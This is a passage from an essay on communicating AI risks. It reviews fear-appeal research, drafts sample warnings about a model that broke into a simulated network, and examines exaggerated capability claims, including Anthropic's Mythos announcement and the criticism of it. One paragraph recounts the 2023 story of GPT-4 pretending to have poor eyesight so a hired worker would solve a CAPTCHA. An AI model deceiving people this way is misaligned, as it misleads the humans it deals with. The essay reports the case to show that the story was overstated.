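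The result supports neither the linear model, which predicts that high fear works better than moderate fear, nor the curvilinear model, which predicts that it works worse. High fear did no better than moderate fear, and not clearly worse. Since frightening messages did beat mild ones or none overall, effectiveness most likely rises with fear up to a moderate level and then levels off.

The lack of a detectable benefit does not rule one out, because the interval runs from a loss of 0.34 to a gain of 0.24, which is nearly as large as the average effect of fear appeals. High fear did better in 9 of the 21 samples, worse in 10, and made no difference in 2. One sample, a group of 59 people who had already had the vaccine the message recommended, had an outlying result of −2.58. A simple average of the other 20 is about +0.06, so the sign of the overall difference depends on that one sample.

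The plateau may have occurred because the "high" messages didn't frighten people more than the "moderate" ones, or because the extra fear didn't make the messages more persuasive. The studies can't settle this because people in only 71 of the 248 samples were asked how afraid they were. In those 71, the frightening messages raised reported fear by a full standard deviation. The effect on fear was much larger than the effect on persuasion, so a presenter who judges a session by the audience's gasps will overestimate what it achieved.

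Mentioning death didn't reliably help. Among samples that measured the outcome on the same day, messages that used the word "death" had an average effect of d = 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that didn't. Researchers hadn't randomly assigned the word, so other differences between the messages may explain the gap. The result is still a reason to doubt that warning of human extinction at the end of a cybersecurity briefing will make companies install updates sooner.

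### Severity, personal risk and pictures

A presenter can make a threat stronger by describing a worse outcome or by making it seem more likely to happen to the listener. Psychologists call the first severity and the second susceptibility.

| What the message contained | Average d | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High severity and high susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| High susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
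| High severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
| Text | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 93 |
| Pictures or video | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 73 |

Messages that emphasised only severity had a smaller average effect, and for behaviour specifically their interval included zero (−0.08 to 0.42). Messages that emphasised both severity and susceptibility had a clearer effect on behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). The intervals in the table overlap, and the estimate for susceptibility alone comes from only 20 samples, so the evidence only slightly favours telling people how the threat applies to them.

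Addressing people personally can also annoy them. *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* (2024) reports an online experiment in which climate messages that appealed to individuals made people feel their freedom was under greater threat than messages about policy did, and this made them more resistant. These findings are compatible, because a presenter can tell lawmakers that their own hospitals are at risk and then ask them to change the law rather than their habits.

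The result for pictures is surprising because presenters tend to assume that video is the stronger medium. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the medium made no difference because the intervals overlapped. But two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the averages is statistically significant. Calculating the difference directly gives text an advantage of 0.16, with an interval from just above zero to 0.32.

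This is weak evidence that text works better. The paper made many such comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. The text and video messages also came from different experiments on different topics. But the result is a reason not to spend heavily on a film in the belief that pictures persuade more. Pictures may raise concern but have little other effect, which would fit the earlier finding that vivid stories about AI victims worried readers more than statistics did.

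### What the critics object to

A group of Dutch psychologists, including Gerjo Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and Robert Ruiter, has argued for years that fear appeals are much less useful than campaigners believe. Kok also co-authored the breast cancer experiment. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) wrote that the reasoning behind fear appeals is intuitive but true only under "specific, rare circumstances", chiefly when people are already confident that they can deal with the threat.

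Critics of fear-appeal research object mainly to the design of the experiments. A frightening message is often longer and more informative than the mild one, and may give better advice, so the fear may not be what changed people's minds. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) therefore included only experiments that varied the threat and the advice separately and then measured what people did. Only six studies qualified, and the average effect of the threat on behaviour was d = 0.11, which wasn't statistically significant. Six studies are too few to show that fear has no effect, but finding only six shows how little good evidence on behaviour there was.

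Studies of fear appeals still rarely measure behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, found 54 articles, most published since 2020. Fear appeals often improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, tetanus vaccine uptake was the same whether or not the health workers' flipchart included a fear appeal. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* found that some messages persuaded people but none increased donations to environmental causes.

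Critics also doubt that the results apply outside the laboratory. The average participant in the 248 samples was 23 years old, and more than half of the samples consisted of university students. Research on driving shows that a message can frighten people without changing much else. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments and found that threatening messages greatly increased drivers' fear (r = 0.64, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Yet the 27 samples on driving safety in the larger meta-analysis had an average effect of only d = 0.11, with an interval that included zero.

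Defenders of fear appeals can answer some of these criticisms fairly well. One criticism is that ethical rules keep laboratory messages too mild to be informative. *How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* compared 80 measurements of fear after experimental messages with 19 after events such as wars and hurricanes, and found that the levels were about the same. The comparison is hard to take at face value, because a student rating a video and a hurricane survivor may mean different things by "very afraid". But it does make it less likely that researchers have missed a harmful effect because their messages were too mild.

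In *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018) replied to Kok's group that recent evidence shows pictorial warnings do reduce smoking. This may not apply to AI demonstrations, because a smoker sees such a warning many times a day and a lawmaker may see only one demonstration a year.

Bigsby and Albarracín's later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), partly addressed the objection about outcomes by excluding attitudes. It combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people and found an average effect on intentions and behaviour of d = 0.31. Checks for missing unfavourable studies barely changed the estimate. The result is not fully independent of the earlier meta-analysis, because Albarracín worked on both and they share many experiments. Most samples measured either intentions or behaviour, so the average is weak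 evidence about behaviour alone.

The later paper's most important result for AI may be the one for messages about the environment and society. Most fear appeals concern a threat to the listener's own body that the listener can prevent, but a cyberattack on a distant company is more like an environmental threat such as a melting glacier. The average effect of environmental and social messages was only d = 0.06, which gives a person who saw the message about a 52 per cent chance of outscoring someone who didn't. The earlier meta-analysis estimated d = 0.24 for a similar category, with a wide interval.

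Cybersecurity experiments don't yet offer much guidance on how strongly to depict a threat. Their designs and results varied so much that Renaud and Dupuis (2020) could not easily derive recommendations, and proposed a standard procedure for future experiments.

The critics are right that the evidence on behaviour is limited and that campaigners trust fear too much, but they have not shown that a moderately frightening message usually does harm. A small average effect on intentions seems well established, at least for health.

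### Making a distant risk feel close

If AI risks fail to move people because they seem remote, a presenter could try to make them feel nearer rather than more terrible. Climate and environmental research gives this some support. *When a bleak future comes closer* (2024) found that fear messages were better at making people recognise a problem when they placed the threat in the near future. A meta-analysis, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), found that stories raised perceived risk and the intention to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on circumstances.

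*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took the idea further by having people write stories about themselves. A participant fills in a form about their life. A program that uses a language model then writes an opening scene, such as the start of a satellite cyberattack on an ordinary day, and works out how the event might affect that person. The participant continues the story, and whenever they pause, the program suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

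The researchers ran one experiment on cuts to science funding and another on satellite cybersecurity. Some participants spent six or seven minutes writing with the program. Others read an expert's story on the same subject, or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. All of them then answered questions about how close the issue felt and what policies they supported. The differences, in standard deviations, were:

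| Advantage of the personal story | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cybersecurity (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Both experiments made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount, but policy support rose substantially only for satellites. The researchers suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. AI hacking may now be in between, since it gets plenty of coverage but few people have settled views on policies such as testing rules for models.

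More than a third of participants' substantive criticisms of the satellite stories were about implausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the other experiment, a 14-month wait for a specialist helped some people imagine the problem but gave others a specific claim to reject. Some became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. The satellite stories drew more complaints about implausibility but also changed more minds, so implausibility didn't prevent persuasion overall.

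The experiments are a limited guide to AI demonstrations. The researchers questioned participants immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted a week. The expert's story about science funding was about a girl whose cancer was cured, not a delayed appointment, so the plot may explain some of the difference between the groups. And the participants wrote for several minutes, which a committee of lawmakers is unlikely to do.

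### Persuasion without accuracy

Developers can use almost none of this research to judge whether a message leaves people with accurate beliefs. Fear-appeal experiments measure how far a message moves people towards a recommendation, so an exaggerated message can score as well as an accurate one.

Suppose two presenters urge companies to install the update for the flaw that the example model exploited. One accounts for defenders and estimates the expected harm at $60 million a year, while the other ignores them and estimates $360 million. If 60 per cent of each audience intends to install the update, the two messages would count as equally effective in a fear-appeal study. But the second audience would have the wrong estimate, and might use it when making decisions about insurance or legislation.

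Health researchers can fairly judge a fear appeal by whether it moves people towards the recommended action, because that action is usually right. A smoker who overestimates the risk of lung cancer and quits has still done something sensible. With AI, the recommended action is often disputed. A lawmaker who overestimates the danger may vote for a bad law, and one who has heard several frightening briefings may already overestimate it. Another successful fear appeal would then make the error worse.

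A 1974 experiment in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data shows how little persuasion depends on truth. It compared more frightening messages about drugs with less frightening ones. For marijuana, the more frightening message had almost no effect on people who didn't use it (d = −0.05) and a slightly negative one on those who did (−0.17). For a drug the researchers had invented, the effect was 1.66, which means that someone who saw the more frightening message had an 88 per cent chance of outscoring someone who saw the less frightening one. People knew nothing about the invented drug that could help them resist the message. Most audiences for AI demonstrations know roughly as little about network intrusion or virology, so they may be easy to persuade and easy to mislead.

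A message can change people's fear and intentions without clearly changing how much risk they perceive. *When information security depends on font size* describes an experiment in which nearly 1,500 people saw computer security warnings that varied in prominence and severity. The groups differed in how afraid they were and in what they intended to do, but not significantly in how vulnerable they thought they were.

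Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their program, which could make "real or manufactured risks feel personally relevant" whether or not they are accurate. A vividly imagined event can seem more probable than it is, but they measured whether people could imagine a satellite attack and its effects on their lives, not how likely people thought one was.

### Staging the example model

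The developer should avoid wording as mild as "some ability to compromise test systems", which conveys almost no threat and is unlikely to move anyone. Showing the recording beside the full test results conveys a serious threat without exaggerating it.

There is little reason to add music, a countdown clock or a re-enactment of a hospital losing power, since on present evidence they would have no detectable benefit. The re-enactment would also imply something that the developer hasn't tested, and the audience might well believe it. If the developer wants to show severity, it can give the assumed cost of a break-in, $3 million, and say where the figure comes from.

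Personal risk deserves more attention than it usually gets, but it should be stated as a number. Suppose 5,000 companies use the vulnerable program, all are equally likely to be targeted, and the earlier estimate of 20 break-ins a year is right. Each company then has about a 1 in 250 chance of a break-in each year, and an expected annual loss of $12,000. "You could be next" is true of all 5,000 companies but doesn't help any of them decide whether the update is worth an evening's work. An IT manager can use the $12,000 figure to make that decision and show it to whoever approves the overtime.

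With lawmakers, the presenter can name the hospitals or water companies in their districts that use the program, if those organisations agree and have already installed the update. This makes the threat more relevant to the lawmakers without exaggerating it. The chairman's question about kidnapping at the closed House session also made the threat personal, but a briefer who makes a threat personal should also say how likely it is.

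No study can establish exactly what counts as "moderate" for the developer's own audience, but the developer could test a plain version and a more dramatic one on small groups. If the dramatic version gets more companies to install the update but leaves them believing the harm is $360 million a year, the developer should use the plain one and look for a better way to get the update installed.

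## Telling the audience what can be done

An IT manager who has watched the example model break into a network will want to know how to keep it out of hers. A message's answer to this is called efficacy information. It covers response efficacy, which is whether the recommended action works ("This update removes the flaw"), and self-efficacy, which is whether she can take that action ("You can install it in an evening").

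The main theories of fear appeals predict that a frightening message will work poorly without efficacy information, which tells people what they can do about the threat. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this claim from a weak one. In the strong version, a fear appeal without efficacy information backfires, leaving people less willing to act than if they had seen a milder message or none. In the weak version, it is only less effective than it would have been with the information. If the strong version is right, a developer that has found a danger but has no remedy to offer could do harm by warning people. If only the weak version is right, a warning is still worth giving.

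### How much efficacy information helps

In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, fear appeals had an average effect of d = 0.43 in the 92 samples whose message included an efficacy statement, and 0.21 in the 154 whose message didn't. The 95 per cent intervals, 0.31 to 0.55 and 0.13 to 0.29, don't overlap. If 10 in 100 companies would have installed the update anyway, an effect of 0.21 would raise that to about 14, and an effect of 0.43 to about 19. Among the 5,000 companies that use the vulnerable program, the larger effect would mean about 275 more updates.

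This comparison can't show that the efficacy statements caused the difference, because the messages with and without them mostly came from different experiments. Researchers who included a remedy may also have chosen problems that were easier to solve.

Better evidence comes from experiments that give everyone the same threat but only some people the efficacy information. In 19 such comparisons with 2,166 people, Bigsby and Albarracín found that the information raised intentions and behaviour by d = 0.79. Peters and colleagues, looking only at behaviour, found a similar effect of 0.71 when the threat was high. Both figures are more than twice the average effect of the threat itself, so a presenter with spare time should probably use it to explain what the audience can do.

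The gain for an AI developer may be smaller, though. A developer with a working fix is choosing between describing it and leaving it out, but in some of these experiments the comparison group read that the remedy was unreliable or difficult. This makes the difference between the groups larger than it would be if the comparison group's message hadn't mentioned a remedy.

### Whether leaving out the remedy backfires

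*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* gives the strong claim some support. It found that strong fear produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the subject, when combined with a low-efficacy message, and the most behaviour change when combined with a high-efficacy one. Peters and colleagues found that a threat affected behaviour only when efficacy was high. They concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only after pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy. But the two larger meta-analyses found that fear appeals had positive average effects even without efficacy information.

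| Meta-analysis | Experiments it accepted | Outcomes | Effect of the threat with efficacy information | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies that varied threat and efficacy independently | Behaviour | 0.31 | None detected (low efficacy) |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples that varied the threat | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons that varied the threat | Intentions and behaviour | 0.35 (response efficacy) | 0.18 |

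Much of the disagreement comes from the rules for including studies. Peters and colleagues applied a strict rule, which left them with too few studies to tell no effect from a small positive one. Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data, but they included attitudes, which may be easier to change than behaviour, and they counted any efficacy statement, whether it was about the remedy working or the person being able to carry it out. Bigsby and Albarracín coded these two kinds of information separately, and distinguished messages that criticised the remedy from messages that didn't mention it.

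The reviews also measured different things. Defensive reactions don't prove that a message backfired, because someone can resent a briefing, avoid the subject for a week and still install the update. Likewise, a minority of people can stop listening even when the average effect is positive.

In 12 of the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues list, researchers tested a threat with both a weaker and a stronger efficacy message. The threat's average effect, unweighted by experiment size, was about 0.13 with the weakest efficacy message and 0.78 with the strongest. With the weakest message, the effect was negative in 7 of the 12 experiments, though barely in two of those. This is less comforting than the overall average of 0.21 and close to what Peters and colleagues found.

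Some of the negative results may depend on whether the weaker message left out efficacy or cast doubt on it. Three of the 12 experiments had a group with no efficacy message, and the threat's effects there were −0.20, 0.59 and 1.42. Bigsby and Albarracín quote or describe discouraging wording in three others, such as a warning that people can catch HIV even while using a condom, and the effects in those were −0.60, −0.19 and −0.19. But these groups had only 22 to 55 people each, and Bigsby and Albarracín still found an average effect of 0.23 across all 17 comparisons in which a message cast doubt on the remedy.

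There is therefore good evidence for the weak claim but not for the strong one, at least for messages that don't mention a remedy. A developer without a fix needn't fear that a warning will usually make people less careful, but it should expect the warning to achieve little. Some of the audience may also deny the danger to calm themselves, and so underestimate it.

### Whether people need to hear that they can do it

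According to the extended parallel process model, for a fear appeal to succeed, people need to believe both that the remedy works and that they can carry it out. Bigsby and Albarracín found a benefit only from information that the remedy works. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 when they included information that people could carry out the remedy, and 0.31 when they included no information about this.

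That result is surprising, and the evidence for it is limited. Two thirds of the comparisons contained no self-efficacy information, and the rest usually combined it with information about the remedy. Only Wurtele and Maddux's 1987 experiment on exercise varied the two kinds separately, and its results make little sense on any theory. The threat's effect was 1.42 with neither kind of information, −0.11 with self-efficacy information alone, 0.75 with information about the remedy alone, and 1.22 with both. Each figure comes from 40 women and could easily be off by 0.6 in either direction.

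Telling people that they are capable may also fail to convince them. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment that varied the threat and efficacy information in an article about the pandemic. The more threatening version raised perceived threat but not intentions, and the efficacy wording barely changed how effective people thought they could be. In *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, adding coping information to a threatening message didn't significantly raise intentions either, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a gain.

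A 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, selected studies in which people's beliefs had changed. Programmes that raised only the belief that the remedy works had an effect of 0.38, while those that also raised people's confidence in themselves had an effect of 0.98. Each figure comes from only seven or eight studies, and not all the programmes were fear appeals. Still, the difference suggests that confidence matters and that a reassuring sentence is a poor way to build it.

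A version number, a download link and an estimate of the time required are more likely to give the IT manager confidence than "You can do this!", which is probably worthless to her. She needs those details to install the update anyway.

### Threats that no individual can avert

Neither a lawmaker nor a patient can personally stop the example model from breaking into a hospital. Individuals often can't stop environmental and social threats either, and for those topics Bigsby and Albarracín put the average effect of fear appeals at only 0.06, while Tannenbaum and colleagues put it at 0.24. Only the higher estimate includes attitudes, so these messages may change what people think more than what they do. The gap may also be due to chance, since one estimate is based on 11 comparisons and the other on 13 samples.

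A person facing a collective threat may be sure that she can write to her representative but also sure that the letter will change nothing. Whether she writes may depend on her collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can succeed, and on her political efficacy, the belief that citizens can influence the government. Climate researchers have tested messages about these beliefs on much larger samples than AI researchers have.

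Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 interventions or to a control group. Some participants learned, through a quiz or a list of statements, how much various actions would reduce greenhouse gas emissions. This reliably made people think the actions had more impact, but didn't consistently make them intend to act. Exercises in thinking about the future did better. In some, people imagined a future with or without climate action, and in others they chose a goal and planned the steps and likely obstacles.

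A larger experiment found more promise in messages about collective success. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate*, tested 17 interventions on 31,324 US residents. The outcomes included writing a letter to a representative, which the researchers delivered. In the most consistently effective intervention, the researchers told participants about campaigns that had succeeded, said that taking part makes people happier, and asked them to write about such experiences. This raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

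The two results are compatible. Sinclair and colleagues told people what one person's action would achieve, which for climate change is very little even when the figure is higher than they expected. Goldwert and colleagues told them what a group had already achieved. But their most successful intervention combined several elements, so the belief in collective success may not explain all of its effect. It also worked best among Democrats, while an appeal to the purity of America's natural places was among the most effective overall and had positive effects even among Republicans.

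A message that people share may not lead them to act. Sinclair and colleagues describe an earlier global test of 11 climate interventions. None increased action, and some of the best at encouraging people to share information made them less likely to act. A presenter who chooses between versions of an AI demonstration video by counting shares could therefore pick the wrong one.

Presenters of AI risks could describe collective successes, provided the examples are true. The record rate of patching after Mythos, for example, shows defenders that their profession can respond quickly. Lawmakers need an example of legislation that worked, and there may not yet be one for AI. It would be misleading to use the success of a climate campaign to make people confident in an AI policy that nobody has tried.

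### Wording for three audiences

Before recommending the update, the developer should measure how well it works. Suppose the developer installs it on the simulated network and repeats the 10 undefended runs, and the model gets in twice, by other routes, instead of six times. That is a large improvement, but if the update did nothing, a drop at least this large would still occur about one time in twelve, so more runs would be worthwhile. The developer has already measured the effect of another remedy, active defenders.

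Network defenders need the most detail. The program's maker can send its customers a notice that names the program, which the developer's public recording conceals:

> With its safeguards off, an AI model broke into a simulated company network through a flaw in our remote-login program. It succeeded in 6 of 10 runs with no active defenders. Version 4.2 removes the flaw, but with it installed the model still got in by other routes in 2 of 10 runs, so please keep monitoring your network. Install the update this week. It takes about an evening, and the steps are below. If you can't install it yet, turn off remote logins from outside your network. Then check your login records for the signs of intrusion listed on page 2.

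The notice covers the threat only briefly because security staff may not need much persuading. Bigsby and Albarracín describe an experiment by Nabi and colleagues in which men who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic were more persuaded by efficacy information alone than by a fear appeal. Knowledgeable women responded about equally to both, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The main request is also for a single action. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 for fear appeals that recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for those that recommended a repeated one, such as exercising. Messages with and without efficacy statements happened to have the same two averages, respectively. Monitoring is a repeated behaviour, so the developer may have more success asking a company to sign a contract for it than asking staff to be vigilant.

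Lawmakers can't install anything on a hospital's network, but they can pay for defences and change the rules:

> In our tests, with its safeguards off, the model broke into a simulated company network in 6 of 10 runs. When security staff were watching and responding, it succeeded in 1 of 10. These were small tests, but they suggest that active monitoring stops most of these attacks. If hospitals or water companies in your state can't afford monitoring, you could fund a shared service. You could also require developers, including us, to let outside testers examine a model before release. That would take us time and money, and we can't yet tell you how much it would reduce the risk. We sell security tools, so we'd encourage you to also ask someone who doesn't.

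This version gives the evidence for each option separately. A lawmaker who heard only that "monitoring and outside testing would make hospitals safer" would assume the developer had measured both.

For households, the hardest part is to offer something useful without implying that they can prevent the break-in. The earlier estimate was 20 break-ins a year among 5,000 companies. Someone who is a customer of 10 of those companies has about a 4 per cent chance each year that at least one will suffer a break-in (1 − (249/250)¹⁰). The message could be:

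> An AI model has shown that it can break into some company networks. You can't fix those networks, and you don't need to buy anything or move your money. If you use 10 of the companies at risk, there is roughly a 1 in 25 chance that one of them will have a break-in this year. You can limit the damage by using different passwords for your email and your bank, and by turning on the setting that asks for a code when you log in. These steps make a stolen password much less useful, though they won't stop a break-in.

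In an earlier cybersecurity experiment, which Bigsby and Albarracín quote, van Bavel and colleagues told people that "you can easily minimize the possibility of suffering a cyber-attack" by choosing safe connections, logging out and using secure passwords. This message is encouraging, and it is good advice for protecting personal accounts. It would be false as a response to the example model, because none of those habits keeps an attacker out of a company's network.

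### When no proven remedy exists

Some dangers have no equivalent of the update. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives trained biologists substantial help with a pathogen for which there is no vaccine. An honest message might be:

> We don't know of any measure that would reliably stop a trained person from misusing this ability. We have blocked these requests in our own model, and our testers have not yet bypassed the block. Firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, but we don't know how many attempts that would stop. We are working with them to find out, and will publish our findings by March.

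In the data that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed, messages that cast doubt on the remedy had an average effect of 0.23, compared with 0.18 for messages that said nothing about it. This is some evidence that a developer can admit doubt without making people give up, although most of these messages were about health and there were only 17 comparisons.

The message separates what the developer has done and tested from what might help, and gives a date for further news. A date is useful because people who hear "we are working on it" can't tell whether to expect an answer next week or never. It also lets them ask why if March passes without a report.

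A frightening public demonstration is harder to justify when there is no remedy for the danger it shows, because an attacker could still learn from it while most of the audience could do nothing to protect themselves. The developer would do better to show the full evidence to the DNA firms and health agencies that might find a remedy. It can tell everyone else, including voters, about the danger in a plain announcement without re-enacting it.

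### How false reassurance distorts risk

A presenter who wants to avoid panic may exaggerate the remedy instead of the threat. "Install the update and you're safe" is short and motivating, and it would probably do well in a fear-appeal experiment despite being false.

To see how this could go wrong, suppose that the update cuts the example model's success rate without defenders from 0.6 to 0.2, and that active defenders still stop five successes in six. With 200 attempts a year and $3 million of harm per break-in, the results are:

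| What the companies do | Break-ins a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their defenders but don't update | 20 | $60 million |
| Update and keep their defenders | About 7 | $20 million |
| Update and drop their defenders | 40 | $120 million |

Companies that believe the promise will think their risk is zero when about a third of it remains. If they therefore stop paying for monitoring, they will suffer twice as many break-ins as they would have without the update. Few companies would dismiss their whole security team over one notice, but even a partial cut could cancel some of the benefit.

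The developer can avoid this by stating the remaining risk along with the reduction. "The update prevents about two thirds of these break-ins, and active defenders stop most of the rest" is nearly as short as the false promise. It also gives a company a reason to install the update and actively defend its systems.

### Remedies that suit the developer

A developer that decides what action to recommend can pick one that benefits itself. There is a precedent in the oil industry, where British Petroleum developed the approach of encouraging people to calculate their carbon footprints. Sinclair and colleagues point out this origin and say there is little evidence that the approach works, though environmental agencies and charities use it widely. Their own best interventions were substantially more effective than carbon footprint information. They also note the argument that too much attention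 to individual footprints can make policy changes seem less urgent.

Advice to households about passwords is good, but if it is all people hear after a demonstration, they may conclude that their own carelessness is the main problem and pay less attention to the developer's safeguards.

Developers can also recommend their own products. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software. A model that is good at finding flaws suits this work, and the defenders may benefit a great deal. But when one company provides both the alarming demonstration and the remedy, an audience can reasonably ask whether cheaper measures would work as well. Calls for regulation can also be self-interested, if the proposed rules would be easy for a large developer to follow but ruinous for a small rival.

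Nobody knows how much audiences take such motives into account. Tannenbaum and colleagues suspected that fear appeals from companies persuade less than those from trusted public bodies, but most experiments described the source in too little detail for them to test this.

A developer can make its advice more credible by including at least one measure that would cost it money, as the sample message to lawmakers does. It can also ask itself whether it would recommend the same product if a competitor sold it. For the example model, the simplest solution is to let the program's maker and a national cybersecurity agency decide what companies should do. Both have their own interests, and the maker may want to play down the flaw, but neither earns anything when a frightened company buys the developer's model.

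## Avoiding overstatement and having the claim checked

A developer can profit from exaggerating a danger as well as from recommending its own remedy, because a frightening model is usually also impressive. The developer rarely has to say anything false to exaggerate. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the developer tested, what it claims, and whether the two match. In an exaggerated demonstration, the test and the numbers may be sound, but the developer claims more than the test showed.

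### How accurate results become exaggerated claims

The most common way to overstate a capability is to present the best run as typical. In early 2026, a run of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (called Mythos in earlier sections) found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, reports that this run cost less than $50 but was one of about a thousand, which together cost nearly $20,000. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Anyone who budgeted $50 to repeat the result would almost certainly have failed, so the headline "AI finds 27-year-old flaw for $50" would have been true but misleading.

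A developer can make the same mistake with whole tests. Suppose the example model's true success rate without defenders were 40 per cent, and the developer ran five separate tests of 10 runs each. There would be a 60 per cent chance that at least one test had 6 or more successes. If the developer published only that test, "6 of 10" would be accurate but would mislead readers by overstating the model's success rate.

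Leaving out a comparison can make ordinary progress look like a leap. If a company finds ten times as many flaws in its software after adopting a new model, the model may be ten times better at finding them, or the company may have spent ten times as much on the search.

Developers, as well as the press, can also leave out the conditions of a demonstration. In 2023 a story spread that GPT-4 had pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker it hired online to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) notes that people had prompted the model and intervened along the way. OpenAI left this out of its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and failures, and the writer Yuval Noah Harari left it out when he retold the story. Journalists who checked his version against the system card would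 have found that the two agreed.

Some exaggeration comes from confusing what a model can do with what it tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. The example model broke into a network because its testers told it to. That is good evidence of a capability, but it doesn't show that the model would attack a network during an unrelated task. One genuine success proves that a model can do something, but its propensity is how often it does that thing across the situations that arise in ordinary use, so a test in a very unusual situation provides little evidence of it.

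### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had a model, Mythos, that was too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread.

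Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of making a general release. The project gave access to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

The company published more evidence than readers might assume from the alarm that followed. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they ran the model in a sealed environment, gave it the program's source code, and essentially asked it to find a flaw. They explained the OpenBSD flaw in enough detail for a specialist to follow, along with a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. They also acknowledged that the FFmpeg flaw wasn't critical and that the model couldn't produce a working attack from a third flaw, in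 software that runs virtual machines.

Anthropic's most striking comparison was between Mythos and the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic also mentioned engineers with no formal security training who had asked Mythos for an attack in the evening and found a working one in the morning. This is an anecdote, since it doesn't include how often such requests failed.

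Anthropic withheld the model, and it also withheld the details of more than 99 per cent of the flaws because nobody had yet fixed them. The claim of "thousands" of severe flaws therefore rested on extrapolating from 198 of the model's reports. Professional reviewers had checked these reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89 per cent of them. Anthropic reasoned that if the rest were similar, there would be thousands more high-severity flaws and over a thousand critical ones.

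### The objections

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said Anthropic left out information that outsiders needed. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her as saying that the company gave no false-positive rates (how often the model reported a flaw that wasn't there) and no comparison with existing automated tools. She said that withholding the model made Anthropic look responsible while preventing independent experts from checking its claims.

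These requests were reasonable, and answering them would have given attackers almost nothing. A false-positive rate, for example, does not identify a program or a method. Anthropic did say that existing automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem, but one example chosen by the developer is not a systematic comparison.

Security expert Bruce Schneier similarly complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected to an estimate of thousands based on 198 reviews.

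In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport, who writes about technology and work, doubted that anything new had happened. He observed that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws, some of them decades old. Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on one security benchmark and Opus 66.6, which he called solid progress rather than a nightmarish leap. He also cited tests in which small, cheap models had found the same flaws Anthropic was boasting about. He concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them.

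His point about the 500 earlier flaws is good, and it would have helped readers of the more anxious newspaper columnists. The benchmark comparison is weaker, because a rise from 66.6 to 83.1 means the model's failures fell by about half, and scores near the top of a benchmark can't rise much however good the model is.

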